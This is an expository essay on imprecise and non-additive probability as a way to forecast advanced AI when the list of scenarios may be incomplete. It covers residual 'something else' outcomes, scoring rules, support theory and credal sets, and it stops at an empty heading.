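# Imprecise and non-additive probabilities for forecasting advanced AI

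## What a list of AI scenarios can leave out

An imprecise probability is a degree of belief stated as a range, such as 10% to 30%, instead of one number. A non-additive probability is a single number, but the numbers given to mutually exclusive outcomes need not sum to the probability that one of them happens. Statisticians and philosophers use both kinds when evidence is scarce or conflicting, or when nobody can confidently list all the possibilities. The last problem is severe for people who forecast advanced AI. They usually divide a probability of 1 among a few scenarios, but something may happen that nobody listed.

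An outcome is one way things could turn out, and an event is any set of outcomes. For a die, the event "an even number" contains 2, 4 and 6. A credence is a person's degree of belief in an event, from 0 (it certainly won't happen) to 1 (it certainly will). Additivity is the rule that the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities when A and B cannot both happen, so a fair die has a probability of 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6, or 1/2, of showing an even number. A precise forecast gives each event a single probability and follows rules such as additivity. If a list of separate outcomes covers every possibility, their probabilities therefore add up to 1. Such a list is easy to make for a die, because it has six faces and people repeat any throw that doesn't give a clear result.

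The word needs more care with AI. A forecaster might draw up the following list for the end of 2030. The numbers are illustrative.

- (A) AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks exists, and its developers have released it widely: 0.45.
- (B) Such AI exists, but its developers keep it for internal use: 0.30.
- (C) Such AI does not exist, because technical progress stalled: 0.10.

The probabilities sum to 0.85, and D covers every other outcome. For example, governments might halt the largest training runs. The AI would then not exist, but C would also be false, since it covers only a technical stall. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers a limit or an outright pause, by the labs or by governments, a real possibility. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive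 in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. That condition is legitimate, but a reader who forgets it implicitly gives such a slowdown a probability of zero.

### Lists that forecasters use

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts, LEAP, is described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). It includes three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress. Experts estimate what percentage of the panelists will choose each scenario as "best matching" the state of AI at the end of that year. A critic's post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), quotes the question in full. The average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose rapid and 28% to choose slow, which leaves 49% for moderate (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

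The critic objected that the institute had reported these shares as the probabilities of the scenarios. The objection is sound, because an expert who felt sure of moderate progress but expected half the panel to disagree could have given the same figures. The institute then changed its wording, according to an update in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

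"Best matching" has another problem that rewording does not fix. Panelists have to pick one of the three scenarios, even if 2030 resembles none of them. In that case, the votes go to the closest one, and the result does not show that all three fit poorly.

A list can also leave gaps when one entry combines too many developments. Scenario 5 in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* combines a take-off in AI progress with severe risks from misaligned systems (roughly, systems whose aims differ from what people intended), widespread job losses and a race in which safety comes second. Equally fast progress with aligned systems would need a separate entry.

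Any scenario missing from the list is also missing from the forecasts built on it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports expert estimates of the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. For 2030, the median expert estimate was 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. These estimates differ more than twelvefold, and neither applies to a future that fits neither description.

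### Grading a single probability

A major practical advantage of precise forecasts is that anyone can grade them afterwards. A scoring rule turns a forecast and a result into a penalty. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the Brier score is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is −log of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better under both. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) notes that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

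Both rules are strictly proper: a forecaster expects the lowest penalty by reporting the true belief, and no other report does as well. Scenario A shows why. The forecaster believes A has probability 0.45 and wonders whether to report some other p. With probability 0.45 the Brier penalty will be (1 − p)², and with probability 0.55 it will be p². The expected penalty is

0.45(1 − p)² + 0.55p² = (p − 0.45)² + 0.2475.

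The square on the right is zero at p = 0.45 and positive everywhere else, so the expected penalty is 0.2475 for an honest report of 0.45 and 0.27 for an inflated report of 0.60. For the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is −0.45 log p − 0.55 log(1 − p). Its slope is zero where 0.45/p = 0.55/(1 − p), which again gives p = 0.45. With natural logarithms, the expected penalty is 0.688 for the honest report and 0.734 for the report of 0.60.

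Some simple rules lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y. A forecaster who believes the event has a probability of 0.45 would expect a penalty of 0.45(1 − p) + 0.55p, or 0.45 + 0.10p, and would minimize it by reporting 0 instead of 0.45.

The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper rules, but they penalize a confident wrong forecast differently. If ten events all happen, a forecaster who gave each of them 0.6 has an average Brier score of 0.16 and an average logarithmic score of 0.51, where lower is better. A forecaster who gave nine of them 0.99 and the tenth 0.001 has a better Brier score, 0.10, but a worse logarithmic score, 0.70. As Waghmare and Ziegel point out, different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is. This matters for incomplete lists because, when an event happens that a forecaster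 gave probability 0, the Brier penalty is 1, its maximum, while the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

One penalty on one question is weak evidence about a forecaster, so people also look for calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. But calibration alone is easy to achieve. If an event happens on 45% of occasions, anyone can be perfectly calibrated by saying 45% every time, but those forecasts don't show on which occasions the event is more likely.

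Meteorologists deal with this by splitting the Brier score into parts. The skill score in *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) measures improvement over a forecaster who always states the long-run frequency, and it is proportional to resolution minus reliability. Resolution is high when the forecasts separate occasions when the event is common from those when it is rare. Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. The forecaster who always says 45% has zero for both, and therefore zero skill.

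Checking calibration takes many questions with known answers. Whether or not A happens by the end of 2030, that one outcome cannot show whether 0.45 was well calibrated. The evidence has to come from the forecaster's record on other questions, which may not resemble this one much.

### Three gaps in knowledge

The mildest gap is doubt about a probability. The forecaster has listed an outcome and knows what it would look like, but has no good grounds for preferring 0.45 to 0.35 or 0.55. Lifland and colleagues, for example, put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Across all the LEAP questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute roughly half of the variation in forecasts to the experts' own uncertainty and half to disagreement among them. Fioretti (2023), in *Sherlock Holmes Doesn’t Play Dice*, uses the phrase "known unknowns" for unknown probabilities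 of known possibilities.

A forecaster may also list an outcome only in coarse terms, and matrix multiplication provides a clear recent example. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the textbook method for multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found that about n^2.81 is enough. Researchers have since looked for the smallest power of n that any method can approach, called the exponent of matrix multiplication. It cannot be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries. By 2024, the best known method had reached about 2.371.

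Many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2, as Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. IFLScience's *Chasing Perfection in a Long-Standing Theoretical Computing Riddle* attributes this view to "most experts in the field". Taste was part of the reason. In Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), the computer scientist Chris Umans says he wants the answer to be 2 "because it's beautiful", while Strassen said no several times when a colleague asked whether anyone could reach 2. In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is 9/4 and, as Maier describes, formalized that value in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

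A forecaster in 2021 could have listed two possibilities for the exponent of matrix multiplication, "exactly 2" and "more than 2". The list was complete, so the two probabilities could add to 1, and a probability of 0.2 on "more than 2" was assigned to an event that contains 9/4. But that event also included every other value from just above 2 to about 2.373, and the list gave no indication that the exponent would be 9/4 or why. The proof shows that a faster method would allow mathematicians to compress certain networks, built to test whether the words in a list are all different, below a limit that other new results establish. The range of possible values narrowed sharply only in the last two months, after OpenAI's collection of AI-generated results lowered the upper bound to below 2.258 in late September and to 9/4 on 2 October.

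Whether coarseness does any harm depends on what people want the forecast for. Mathematicians state the running times of many algorithms in terms of this exponent, so anyone who wanted to calculate those times needed its value, and "more than 2" was not enough. Scenario C is coarse in the same way. Progress might have stalled by 2030 for lack of electricity or lack of ideas, and the two cases lead to quite different situations in 2035.

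A list can also leave out outcomes that the forecaster has not conceived of at all. Philosophers call both this and the coarse case unawareness. No one can give a current example of an unconceived outcome, because naming one means conceiving of it, and it can then go on the list, if only in outline. A forecaster can truthfully believe "something will matter in 2030 that has never crossed my mind" without being able to give an example. The examples therefore all come from the past, and each concerns particular people at a particular time. Quanta Magazine reports that for centuries people took n³ to be the fastest that anyone could multiply matrices. They had not considered a faster method as a possibility, so they had not given it even a low probability.

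Fioretti gives a global pandemic in this century and the financial crisis of 2008 as examples of events that nobody had conceived beforehand. The pandemic is a poor example, since epidemiologists had warned of one for decades in general terms, without knowing when it would come or which virus would cause it. His suggestion for the present is more useful, which is to measure how much to fear unconceived events by the conflict in the evidence. The more the facts contradict a forecaster's accepted account of causes and effects, the more reason there is to expect something the account does not include.

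### Where the missing 0.15 can go

The forecaster who stopped at 0.85 has four ways to treat the rest.

| Treatment of the 0.15 | A | B | C | D | Held elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread it over A, B and C | 0.529 | 0.353 | 0.118 | 0 | nothing |
| Give it to D | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | nothing |
| Leave it uncommitted | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.15, common to A, B, C and D |
| Place it outside the list | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | not an entry | 0.15, attached to no listed outcome |

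Spreading the missing 0.15 over the listed scenarios means dividing each number by 0.85. This keeps the proportions, so A is still one and a half times as probable as B, and brings the total to 1. It is right for someone who thinks the list is complete and the numbers fell short of 1 only by mistake. For anyone else it makes a strong claim, because it gives D probability 0, and a government pause in 2029 would then bring the infinite logarithmic penalty.

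Assigning the 0.15 to D makes "something else" a residual event with its own probability. The forecast is then precise again and can be scored with either rule. But the forecaster must commit to 0.15, rather than 0.05 or 0.30, for a mixture of things that are easy to name and things that no one has thought of.

A forecaster who is unwilling to say how the 0.15 divides among A, B, C and D can leave it uncommitted, assigning it to the four together. The probability of A is then between 0.45 and 0.60, and that of D is between 0 and 0.15. Sets of probabilities and belief functions can both represent this. Fioretti compares uncommitted weight to the suspended judgement of a judge or detective, who may assign it to one possibility or another as the inquiry goes on.

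Fioretti wants to allow weight outside the list, and he rejects the residual event, D, as an "easy but illusory solution". He worries that once D is on the list, the list is complete by definition, and the forecaster can file every disturbing clue under D and carry on as before. A person can bet on D and win, because anyone can check on the last day of 2030 whether A, B and C have all failed to occur. The 0.15 outside the list measures how far the forecaster distrusts the list, and nobody can bet on it because it corresponds to no event that the forecaster has described.

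## Giving "something else" a probability of its own

A forecaster who gives the missing 0.15 to D stays within ordinary probability. Philosophers of science, who needed such an entry to compare scientific theories, call it the catch-all hypothesis, a term from the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, uses the example of the nineteenth-century dispute over whether light consists of particles or waves. The two theories could not both be true, but both could be false, so a complete list needed a third entry. Pierre Duhem had made the same point about light in 1906, in a passage that *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) quotes. If one of two contradictory theorems of geometry is false, the other must be true, but Duhem doubted that this ever holds for two hypotheses in physics.

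Shimony argued from the history of science that hypotheses put forward by serious scientists sometimes succeed, so none should start at zero. But science is hard, and the right answer has often been one that nobody had thought of at the time. As Salmon reports, Shimony concluded that the stated hypotheses should start with fairly low probabilities and the catch-all with a fairly high one. He did not want to put a number on the catch-all, and Wenmackers and Romeijn agree with him. A forecaster who gives the catch-all a probability of 0.15 therefore accepts Shimony's case for reserving some probability for it but ignores his advice to leave the amount unspecified.

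Rescaling A, B and C to 0.529, 0.353 and 0.118 instead would give D a probability of zero. That breaks what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which reserves probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and logical truths. Learning from evidence multiplies each probability by some factor, so a probability of zero stays zero. If a government halt ruled out A, B and C, a forecaster who had rescaled could not update, because every outcome still possible would have started at zero.

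Leaving D off the list doesn't always mean that the forecaster considered it and gave it zero probability, though. The forecaster may never have thought of it. *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives a simple test for telling the two cases apart, in which someone says "x might or might not happen", a statement that conveys no information. A person who has already considered and dismissed x will carry on as before, but one who had never thought of x may change plans.

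### What a reserve costs and what it saves

Suppose one forecaster gives D 0.15 and another gives it 0.01, and they agree about the proportions of A, B and C. The second forecaster's probabilities for A, B and C are then the first's multiplied by 0.99/0.85, which gives 0.524, 0.349 and 0.116. Their logarithmic penalties, again with natural logarithms, are as follows.

| What happens | Penalty with D = 0.15 | Penalty with D = 0.01 | Effect of the larger reserve |
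|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.799 | 0.646 | costs 0.152 |
| B | 1.204 | 1.052 | costs 0.152 |
| C | 2.303 | 2.150 | costs 0.152 |
| D | 1.897 | 4.605 | saves 2.708 |

The cost is the same for A, B and C because both forecasters keep the same proportions among them, so the difference is always log(0.99/0.85). If q is the chance of D, the larger reserve pays on average when

2.708q > 0.152(1 − q),

that is, when q is above 0.053. Anyone who thinks that the list has more than about a one in nineteen chance of failing should prefer a reserve of 0.15 to one of 0.01.

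Reporting too low a probability for D is also the larger of the two possible mistakes. Reporting 0.01 when D really has a chance of 0.15 adds 0.277 to the expected penalty, while reporting 0.15 when the chance is really 0.01 adds only 0.124. Cutting the reserve from 0.01 to zero is even worse, because it lowers the penalty by 0.010 if a listed scenario happens and makes it infinite if none does.

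The logarithmic score does not reward a forecaster for knowing what lies inside D. Suppose a more careful forecaster splits D into a government halt, with probability 0.10, and everything else, with 0.05. If the halt happens, this forecaster's penalty is −log 0.10, or 2.303, while a forecaster who gave D a single probability of 0.15 gets 1.897, so the more informative forecast scores worse. Scores are comparable only between forecasts over the same list of outcomes, so a grader has to add the 0.10 and 0.05 back together before comparing the two, which makes the scores equal but discards the extra information.

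### How large the reserve should be

The classic formula for the chance of meeting something new is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Take N observations, sort them into kinds, and count the kinds that occur exactly once. If there are n₁ of those, the estimated probability that the next observation is of a kind not yet seen is

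n₁ / N.

A naturalist who has caught 100 butterflies, with six species represented by a single specimen each, would put the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species at 6/100. If she sets aside each butterfly in turn, exactly six of them belong to a species not found among the other 99. If the next catch is like the earlier ones, it should therefore be a new species about 6% of the time.

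A forecaster of AI could try the same thing with history. Suppose someone takes 20 past technological transitions, sorts them by what mattered most in the first five years (such as falling prices, regulation, or a war), and finds three factors that each appear only once. The estimate is 3/20, which happens to match the 0.15 in the example.

This estimate is much less reliable than the one for butterflies. Biologists largely agree on what counts as a species, but nobody has settled what counts as a kind of technological transition. If the forecaster reclassifies one of the three unusual cases as regulation, the estimate falls to 0.10. Treating every transition as unique gives 20/20, which makes a surprise certain, while grouping them all under "economic forces" gives zero. The formula also assumes that the next case comes from the same source as the earlier ones. That is reasonable for butterflies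 in one meadow, but it is close to the point in dispute for AI that can do the work of top experts, since none of the 20 earlier technologies could do research on its own successor.

Another method is to count how often an option such as "other", which many multiple-choice forecasting questions include, turned out to be correct in questions that have already closed. If it was correct in 6 of 120 questions (an invented figure), the rate would be 0.05, almost exactly the rate at which reserves of 0.15 and 0.01 do equally well.

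Such a count would probably be too low for AI. Question writers prefer questions they can settle cleanly, and most questions close within months. Sites also sometimes cancel a question when events make its wording meaningless, which removes it from the count even though it is a good example of a list that failed. The rate also depends on how broad the options are. "Other" wins less often when the named options are "Republican" and "Democrat" than when they are five particular candidates. A, B and C are fairly broad, but they all concern whether one level of AI exists and who has access to it, and many other developments could make them seem irrelevant by 2030.

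Salmon regards starting probabilities as rough estimates of how often hypotheses of a certain kind succeed, perhaps better stated as intervals. On that view, past rates are the right sort of evidence for D, and the only trouble is that there are so few relevant cases. That seems about right. A decent count of failed lists could show that 0.01 is recklessly low, but it could not settle whether a forecaster should write 0.10 or 0.20 for a transition that happens once.

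### Why people make it too small

Psychologists have found that the number people give to "everything else" hardly depends on how much that category contains. The best-known evidence comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that divide the possible causes of a failure into branches, to judge the safety of complex systems. One group in the study saw a tree for a car that does not start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. They estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch, and on average gave "all other problems" 7.8.

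A second group saw the tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, to which the first group had given a total of 39.0. Since a faulty ignition still stops a car when the diagram doesn't mention it, "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8, but it rose only to 14.0. For a third group, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, the figure should have been 61.1 but was 22.7. Only about a sixth of the missing share went to "all other problems" in the second group, and somewhat more than a quarter in the third. The rest went to the branches still shown. In the second group, for example, the battery's share rose from 26.4 to 43.2. The participants in effect did the same as the forecaster who spreads the missing 0.15 over A, B and C.

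Experienced mechanics did better, but when given an incomplete tree they still raised their estimate for "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have.

The experiments measure consistency between groups and do not compare estimates with repair records, so the people given the full tree may have exaggerated the branches it showed them. Multiplying D by the factor from the car study would also be a mistake, but the direction of the error carries over to AI, as does the finding that knowing the subject reduced the error without removing it.

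Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of causes that the tree does not show them (availability). They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was, separately had people generate causes, and found that availability was part of the explanation across a broad range of conditions. For a forecaster who works alone, then, distrusting the list is not enough to bring the missing scenarios to mind.

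The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description X has some amount of support, s(X), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that X holds rather than Y is

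s(X) / (s(X) + s(Y)).

The crucial assumption is that a description gains support when someone spells out its parts. In one experiment, people put the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58% on average. Others judged the parts separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%. Tversky and Koehler call this pattern subadditive, meaning that people give the whole a lower probability than the sum of its parts.

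To rule out the possibility that people took the mention of cancer as a hint that cancer is common, Tversky and Koehler used a prompt that carried no hint. They asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The average answers for the ten digits still added up to well over 100%.

The formula shows how much the wording of D can matter in the AI forecast. Suppose A, B, C and D, as described in the list, have supports of 45, 30, 10 and 15. D then has a probability of 15/100, or 0.15. Now suppose someone rewrites D as "a government halt, a war that cuts off the supply of chips, or anything else", and these three parts have supports of 10, 6 and 8. D's support is now 24 and its probability is 24/109, or 0.22, although it is the same event.

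The list already favours A and B in this way. They are two halves of a single event, the existence of AI better than top experts, and each has its own description, while D is a single phrase. A forecaster might try to correct this by describing D in as much detail as the others. People who plan searches for missing hikers face the same choice about their residual event, that the hiker has left the search area. In an experiment with 32 experienced planners, those who first went through five ways this could have happened gave it a higher probability.

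But support theory does not identify a neutral description. With enough detail, D could become too large by as much as it now seems too small. Tversky and Koehler found that the effect is weaker when people judge frequencies rather than probabilities, so asking "in how many of 100 such cases?" may help, as long as the forecaster can make sense of 100 cases of something that happens once.

### How likely is the evidence if D is true?

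Once D has a number, new evidence has to change it, and this leads to the main objection to the catch-all. Suppose that by the end of 2028 no developer has announced a training run larger than those of 2027. Call this evidence E. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of A is

P(A | E) = P(A)P(E | A) / [P(A)P(E | A) + P(B)P(E | B) + P(C)P(E | C) + P(D)P(E | D)].

The likelihood P(E | A) is the probability of seeing E if scenario A is under way, and likewise for the other scenarios. A forecaster can at least give reasons for the first three likelihoods. Suppose they are 0.1 for A, 0.2 for B, where developers have reason to keep quiet, and 0.6 for C, where progress has stalled. The first three terms of the sum are then 0.045, 0.060 and 0.060.

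But the forecaster has no way to work out P(E | D), because D does not describe any particular course of events. If P(E | D) is 0.05, the new probabilities are 0.26 for A and 0.04 for D. If it is 0.9, they are 0.15 for A and 0.45 for D. The same evidence can therefore make D either negligible or the most probable option.

Salmon calls the likelihood of the evidence under the catch-all totally intractable, because estimating it means guessing the future history of science. The catch-all covers every theory that nobody has yet proposed, including brilliant discoveries to come. Some of those theories would make the present evidence certain, but that does not determine how probable the evidence is under all of them together.

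How serious this problem is depends on what D contains. A government halt is easy to describe, and a forecaster can judge that E would be very likely under one. Moving the halt out of D and onto the list therefore removes much of the difficulty. Salmon's objection still applies in full to the part of D that nobody can describe.

Salmon's own way out is to compare scenarios in pairs. The long sum under the line is the same for A and for B, so it cancels when one divides the two results:

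P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] = 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

The evidence has changed A from one and a half times as probable as B to three-quarters as probable, whatever the likelihood under D. This ratio is often enough to choose between two theories, which is the kind of choice Salmon had in mind.

Wenmackers and Romeijn build a method on this. They write the catch-all's probability as an unknown, τ, and multiply the probability of each stated hypothesis by 1 − τ. In the AI example, A has probability 0.529(1 − τ), which is about 0.45 if τ is 0.15 and about 0.26 if τ is 0.5. Since they decline to give τ a value, they can state only ratios and conditional probabilities, such as "0.529 for A if the list is complete". They acknowledge and accept this limitation. They let the scientist suppose that the list is complete until doubts arise, and bring the catch-all back in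 when a new theory appears.

This drawback matters more for forecasting than for science. A ministry deciding whether to prepare for the wide release of such AI needs a probability for A itself, and A can be 1.5 times as likely as B and still be very unlikely. Computing the logarithmic score also requires a numerical probability for whatever happened, which a forecaster who follows Wenmackers and Romeijn strictly has not given.

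Even a definite 0.15 is not enough for some decisions. Dekel and colleagues describe a person who can buy an umbrella, save the money or invest it in Haiti, and who has thought about rain but not about a revolution there. Investing yields 10 without a revolution and −100 with one. This person's table has only one row for rain and one for no rain, so no single payoff is right for the investment in either row. D has the same problem because it includes both a cautious treaty that delays AI by two years and a war that destroys the chip factories. An average of their consequences would be a poor guide to either.

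Fioretti's complaint that a residual event hides troubling evidence is plausible as a description of what people do, although the arithmetic doesn't require it, because the probability of D can rise like any other. The nineteenth-century physicist David Brewster found that sunlight shone through certain gases has sharp dark lines in its spectrum. In Salmon's account, supporters of both the wave theory and the particle theory failed to explain the lines, and with hindsight the catch-all looked very strong. Atomic physics later explained them. Yet Brewster still favoured the particle theory, and most of his colleagues favoured the wave theory.

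Svetlova and van Elst (2014), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, extend the criticism from the residual event to the sets of distributions and non-additive measures that economists have often used in place of a single probability distribution. These alternatives usually still assume a complete list of possible states and represent doubt about which one will come true. Svetlova and van Elst argue that genuine surprises require a model in which the decision maker's list is incomplete.

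### What happens when a new scenario gets a name

A forecaster who names a possibility that used to belong to D has to give it a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives an example from medicine. When doctors discover a new disease, they can add it to the possible causes of a patient's symptoms and remove it from the old catch-all, "something else is causing them". The philosopher John Earman called this shaving off. In the AI forecast, the forecaster might move 0.10 from D to a newly named government halt, leaving 0.05 in D and the other entries unchanged.

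Earman was not satisfied with the idea of a reserve, because each new theory has to take its share from whatever earlier ones have left. If a forecaster reserves 0.15 and every new scenario takes half of what remains, the first gets 0.075 and the fifth gets less than 0.005, although the fifth may be the best of them. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by leaving the size of the reserve, τ, unspecified. They concede that the problem returns once someone fixes τ, as a forecaster does by reserving 0.15.

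Shaving off is also odd because it can only shrink the reserve, yet someone whose list has just proved incomplete has more reason to suspect that it is still incomplete. In Fioretti's account, people ask "Now, what else?" after a shock. The Good–Turing estimate rises after such a surprise, as he would like. If the 21st transition is of a new kind, the count of kinds seen once goes from 3 to 4, and the estimate rises from 3/20 to 4/21, or from 0.15 to 0.19. A forecaster who shaves off a scenario should therefore consider raising the probability of D afterwards and lowering those of A, B and C.

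A new hypothesis can also overcome a small starting probability if it explains existing evidence well. Wenmackers and Romeijn imagine a food inspector who tests five restaurant dishes for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or one in 3,125, for a careless one. If she started with equal probabilities, her odds that the kitchen is careless should now be more than three million to one.

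But five positives would be very surprising even in a careless kitchen, where one or none is the usual result. She now considers a hypothesis that was not on her list, that the test strips are contaminated, which would make five positives certain. If all three hypotheses start out equally probable, contaminated strips are now 1/0.00032, or 3,125, times as probable as a careless kitchen. Even if she had first thought contamination a hundred times less likely than a careless kitchen, it would now be about 31 times as probable.

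The inspector was nearly certain about the kitchen only because she assumed that one of her two hypotheses was true. She could have doubted that assumption before she had a third hypothesis, because what she saw was improbable under both. Low probability alone does not justify suspicion, since any exact sequence of 100 coin tosses is extremely improbable. A forecaster should worry when a result is improbable under every listed scenario and other results were much more likely. This test is also a practical answer to Fioretti, because the forecaster can use it to decide when to look inside D.

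For cases where the old list had no residual event, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the new possibility should take probability from all the old ones in proportion. If a forecaster who had rescaled to 0.529, 0.353 and 0.118 then learns that a government halt is possible and gives it 0.10, the forecaster multiplies the old numbers by 0.9 and gets 0.476, 0.318 and 0.106. A is still one and a half times as probable as B. The name refers to Bayes' rule, which also keeps the ratios but scales the remaining outcomes up when evidence rules one out.

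Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. The key assumption is roughly that learning of a new possibility does not change how a person would choose between options if that possibility were set aside. Someone who preferred a bet on A to a bet on B before hearing of the halt should still prefer it, supposing the halt does not happen.

They have since loosened the model in two ways. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out states that the person had considered possible, so C might drop to zero. Karni and Vierø (2014) model people who expect to discover things that they cannot yet imagine. These people assign a probability to such a discovery and a value to consequences that they cannot describe and that may not exist, which restores something very like D.

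Several philosophers deny that the ratios between old probabilities should always stay the same when someone thinks of a new possibility. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson describe a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she was supposed to be working late. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair and are not merely close friends. Then somebody suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which he had not considered. He now thinks an affair less likely relative to close friendship, because close friends of his might well plan a party. He has learned no new fact about that evening, yet the ratio between the two old probabilities has changed, and the change seems right.

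The same thing could easily happen to A and B. Suppose the forecaster has considered only commercial reasons for releasing or withholding a model, and then hears that a government might require a licence before release. Licensing is a way for B to come about and does not belong in D, so B should gain on A, and the ratio of 1.5 should fall. Reverse Bayesianism suits a new scenario that competes equally with all the old ones, but many new ideas about AI explain how something already on the list might happen.

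Anna Mahtani's objection shows that the rule can contradict itself. Suppose someone is about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. They give heads, tails and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. They then realize that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads and tails should stay equal because the coin is fair, so "lion" must fall below 0.5, which changes its ratio to heads. Before the discovery, "tails" and "lion" described the same possibility, and the person cannot preserve both of their ratios to heads.

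D has the same problem. Suppose a government halt was the only thing the forecaster could imagine under D, so that D and the halt both had 0.15. A, at 0.45, was three times as probable as either. Now the forecaster thinks of a war that cuts off the supply of chips and gives it 0.05. Keeping the ratio of A to D means taking the 0.05 from the halt, which leaves A at 0.45 and the halt at 0.10. Keeping the ratio of A to the halt means scaling everything down by 5%, which leaves A at about 0.43 and the halt at about 0.14, and raises D to about 0.19. The ratio of A to B doesn't help in choosing, because it is 1.5 either way. The choice depends on whether the 0.15 was a reserve for any outcome missing from the list or only an estimate for the halt. If it was a reserve, the 0.05 comes out of that reserve. Otherwise there was no reserve to draw on, and everything is scaled down.

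## Sets of probabilities and interval forecasts

A forecaster who can't say how the missing 0.15 divides among A, B, C and D can keep every possible division. The result is a credal set, a set of probability distributions that together represent one person's belief. Each member is an ordinary precise forecast, and the belief is imprecise because the forecaster declines to pick one. Bradley's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2019) finds precedents in Keynes and even Boole, but dates serious philosophical work on the idea from Isaac Levi in the 1970s.

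In the AI example, the credal set contains every distribution that gives at least 0.45 to A, 0.30 to B and 0.10 to C. One member gives the remaining 0.15 to D, another gives it all to A, and others split it in every possible way. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest.

| Event | Lower probability | Upper probability |
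|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0.15 |
| A or B | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| not-A (B, C or D) | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The two columns are tied together. In every member the probabilities of A and not-A sum to 1, so the member that gives the most to A gives the least to not-A. Hence

upper probability of A = 1 − lower probability of not-A,

which here is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. This relation is called conjugacy, and it means that a forecaster who has stated the lower probability of every event has also fixed all the upper ones.

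Neither column is additive. The lower probabilities of A and not-A sum to 0.85 and the upper ones to 1.15. The upper probabilities of A and B, 0.60 and 0.45, sum to 1.05, but the upper probability of "A or B" is 0.90 because the same 0.15 cannot be assigned to both A and B.

The intervals also contain less information than the set behind them. Suppose the forecaster trusts the relative proportions of A, B and C and is unsure only how much probability to give D, up to 0.15. D still has the interval [0, 0.15], but A now has [0.45, 0.529], and A is exactly 1.5 times as probable as B in every distribution in this set. In the larger set, that ratio ranges from 1 (0.45 to 0.45) to 2 (0.60 to 0.30). Publishing only the interval for D hides this difference. Different sets can even agree on the lower probability of every event, as Bradley notes. The four distributions that each give the whole 0.15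 to a single outcome produce the same table as the larger set, which also includes distributions that split the 0.15 among outcomes.

### Buying and selling prices

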